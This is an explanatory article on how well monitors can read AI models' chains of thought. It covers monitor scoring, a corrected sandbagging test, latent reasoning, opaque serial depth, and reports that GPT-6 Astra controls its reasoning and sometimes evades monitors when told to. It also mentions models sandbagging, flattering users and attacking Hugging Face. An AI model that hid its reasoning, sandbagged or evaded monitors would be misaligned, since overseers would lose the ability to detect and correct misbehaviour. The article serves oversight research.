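Each test yields a score called g-mean². In its basic form, this is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating runs and clears 80% of the honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

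Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. The main exception was a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is telling users what they want to hear, where monitors did very badly. METR had warned in August that a model can flatter users without writing out any steps.

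Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. If a model does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, its text is not completely faithful, but any monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. Monitoring fails when the relevant information is missing or the monitor can't understand it.

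The evaluators also corrected an error in one of the earlier results. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), monitors seemed to do worse late in training, suggesting that the model was learning to conceal it. The evaluators had run each problem 30 times with a change meant to induce sandbagging and 30 times without it, then kept every problem where sandbagging looked more common with the change. Even if the change had no effect, about half the problems would pass that filter by chance, and monitors would be penalized for failing to detect sandbagging that wasn't there. The new method uses 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to score the monitor. After about 600 training steps, too few problems qualify to give any score, and the apparent decline disappears.

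Guan and colleagues said OpenAI would report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI also added monitorability results to the system cards of four existing models.

### Getting more of the reasoning into text

The December study also suggests that developers could get models to write down more of their reasoning by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training a hundredfold, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

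OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" to mean the extra computation and slight loss of ability that come with choosing the smaller model. Baker and colleagues used the term for what a developer gives up by not training the reasoning. Customers might also have to wait longer for an answer, which the study did not consider. The study trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the results don't show exactly how much computation or ability is traded for monitorability.

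A method that takes less compute is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and read the reasoning it writes before replying. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The replies alone helped less than the reasoning that preceded them. A developer can do this afterward and limit it to cases that look suspicious.

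### Thoughts that skip the words

These proposals assume that models will keep reasoning in words. In December 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) described Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a Meta system that can reason without them. Coconut is the standard example of latent reasoning, or neuralese.

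An ordinary model ends each pass with a long list of numbers, called its last hidden state, and uses it only to choose the next token. While reasoning, Coconut feeds this list directly into the next pass without choosing a token. In the problem about Shawna's father, one pass might end with numbers that represent 9, and the next might multiply 9 by 5. The model would then write 45 without ever writing the 9.

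Reasoning in vectors is attractive because a vector can hold more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. A network can't use all of those bits precisely, but it has room to represent several unfinished ideas together. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut could consider multiple next steps at once, whereas a model that reasons in writing has to commit to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some search-heavy logic problems, with a better balance between accuracy and efficiency.

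Coconut's results count against one of Fabien Roger's reasons for the translucent thoughts hypotheses, that having to choose one word at a time might help a model discard noise. On some tasks, the discarded material is useful. The results don't show that latent reasoning is generally better for large models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut on networks of up to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It also studied a related method called CODI, which trains a model to match, at certain steps, the hidden states of another model that writes its reasoning out. Readable reasoning can therefore be used to train a model that doesn't write out its own.

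If a model reasoned in latent states instead of text, its overseers would lose most of the methods that depend on the text. They could not delete a sentence to see whether the answer changes, or have a second model rephrase the reasoning to break a hidden code. Korbak and colleagues point out that latent reasoning limits what people can see even without any pressure to hide it, so a developer who avoided applying training pressure to the reasoning would be no better off.

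Training also acts more directly on latent reasoning than on written reasoning. Gradients can't pass through the choice of a token, so reinforcement learning mostly works by favoring some of the sentences the model could already write. Latent reasoning uses a continuous list of numbers, and training can adjust each one toward whatever helps the next pass, without being constrained by any human meaning.

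### How much can happen between words

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this concern into a number that a developer can calculate before training begins. It builds on opaque serial depth, the measure by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of how far a system can calculate without a readable step. For a standard transformer the result is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ of the hidden state's length + log₂ of the text's length + 17),

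with both logarithms rounded up. Take an invented model with 80 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers:

| Design | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model reading 2,048 tokens | 6,080 steps |
| The same model reading about a million tokens | 6,800 steps |
| All 80 layers run twice in each pass (2,048 tokens) | 12,160 steps |
| Coconut's method, 100 latent passes in a row (2,048 tokens) | 608,000 steps |

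These steps are much smaller than the ones Roger counted, since he allowed one per layer. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps, and depth has hardly grown in recent years. An ordinary model can write for hours without raising its step count, because the count restarts with every token.

The measure's weakness is its definition of "readable". A token counts if the model first learned its meaning from human material and no later change to the design gave it a different kind of meaning, so reasoning still counts even if reinforcement learning has since turned it into gibberish. Redwood Research deliberately made the rule this permissive to separate today's designs from much deeper ones, and recommends the measure as a complement to tests of monitorability. Redwood wants companies to disclose their models' depth. Customers have little reason to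 ask for this, but a company could publish the figure without revealing much else about its design.

### GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had offered some reassurance in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Researchers test this control by instructing a model to write its reasoning in a particular way. A model that can't follow such instructions would presumably also struggle to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

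OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

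*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary that quotes the system card at length, gives the figures for control. The share of instructions followed, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, was:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra also writes fewer reasoning tokens, which leaves a monitor with less to read. Monitors that see only its actions work better than they did on earlier models, so an overseer would still catch many destructive actions. These monitors are much less useful for catching misconduct that involves withholding effort, such as sandbagging.

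OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The commentary objects that a model could use readable text to work out harmless-looking details of a harmful plan, much as a revolutionary could keep train times in a notebook that the secret police read. The objection is fair, and it also weakens Roger's argument about dangerous plans.

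The limit also depends on how much a model can do without writing, which Roger had to guess in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how long a mathematics problem Astra could solve without written reasoning, measured by the time a human would need. The commentary puts the figure at about 30 minutes, while its author would have expected five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability. The institute warned that the figure may be too high, because some test problems may have been in Astra's training data and it had little time for the evaluation.

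*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gives some support from an informal outside test. Models tracked the value of a variable through lines of simple code, and any run in which a model used reasoning tokens was excluded. Astra's horizon, the length at which it succeeded half the time, was about four times that of Sol, the next-best OpenAI model.

Neither result refutes Roger's claim that a single pass is too shallow for a model to plan the defeat of humanity. Mathematics that takes a person half an hour may take little computation for a network that has memorized most of the relevant theorems. But his comparison with a person who plans a deception for two minutes now gives little reassurance.

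### Why the text became less informative

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the company's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three causes. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Better initial training has also made them much smarter before they write anything. OpenAI still tries to follow its rule of not supervising the reasoning itself.

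Astra also had a change of architecture, which none of those causes involves. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back into it, before writing a token. Companies have two commercial reasons to adopt such designs. Studies have found that they can match ordinary designs with 50% to 90% less computing power, and they can also hide some reasoning from rivals who would like to train their own models on it.

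Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stays legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 position paper, speaking about OpenAI's models, also attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence.

According to the commentary, intelligence probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The drop was larger than the earlier trend suggested and concentrated in tests where honest reasoning would get the model into trouble. OpenAI had also reported that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during training. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how deep the model is.

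If looping caused the decline, developers can reduce it by looping less. If greater intelligence caused it, every better model will be harder to monitor, and developers will need other remedies. OpenAI says in its system card that a few more declines like this one would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehavior.

Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies may copy and extend the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that after OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, investigators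 had used the models' reasoning to work out what happened.

### Reading the network instead

Some people doubt that readable reasoning deserves so much effort. A commenter on the R1 rerun compared monitoring it to searching a teenage niece's phone for suspicious messages, and considered the strange-looking text harmless. A more careful argument is that text could never have shown all of a model's computation. The model does a large computation when it reads the question, and each later pass computes more than its one token reveals. Banning looping and latent reasoning would preserve the text developers have now, but they would still need a way to examine what happens before the first word. Overseers who plan to rely on text may also be unprepared if a cheaper design eliminates it.

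Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a network's internal numbers, or activations, directly into text. One copy of a model learns to write an explanation of an activation, and another copy learns to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards them for an accurate rebuild, on the theory that an explanation must have captured something real if the activation can be recovered from it. The explanations suggested that Claude models were aware of being tested in 26% of problems on a programming benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also trained a small model to have a hidden motive, which an automated investigator identified in 12% to 15% of attempts with the explanations and less than 3% without them. The explanations can be wrong, and sometimes mention details that were never in the conversation, so Anthropic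 looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so monitoring long transcripts in full would take too much compute.

Redwood Research would not count such explanations as readable steps if developers put them inside a model to replace its reasoning. Training that rewards text for carrying information about activations does not require the words to keep their ordinary meaning, so a hidden code could earn the same reward. The explanations are safer as a tool for examining a finished model, because the model does not need to be able to use them. Pachocki hopes for monitors that read the chain of thought and also have direct access to the network's internals. For now, he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far developers can trust their monitoring.
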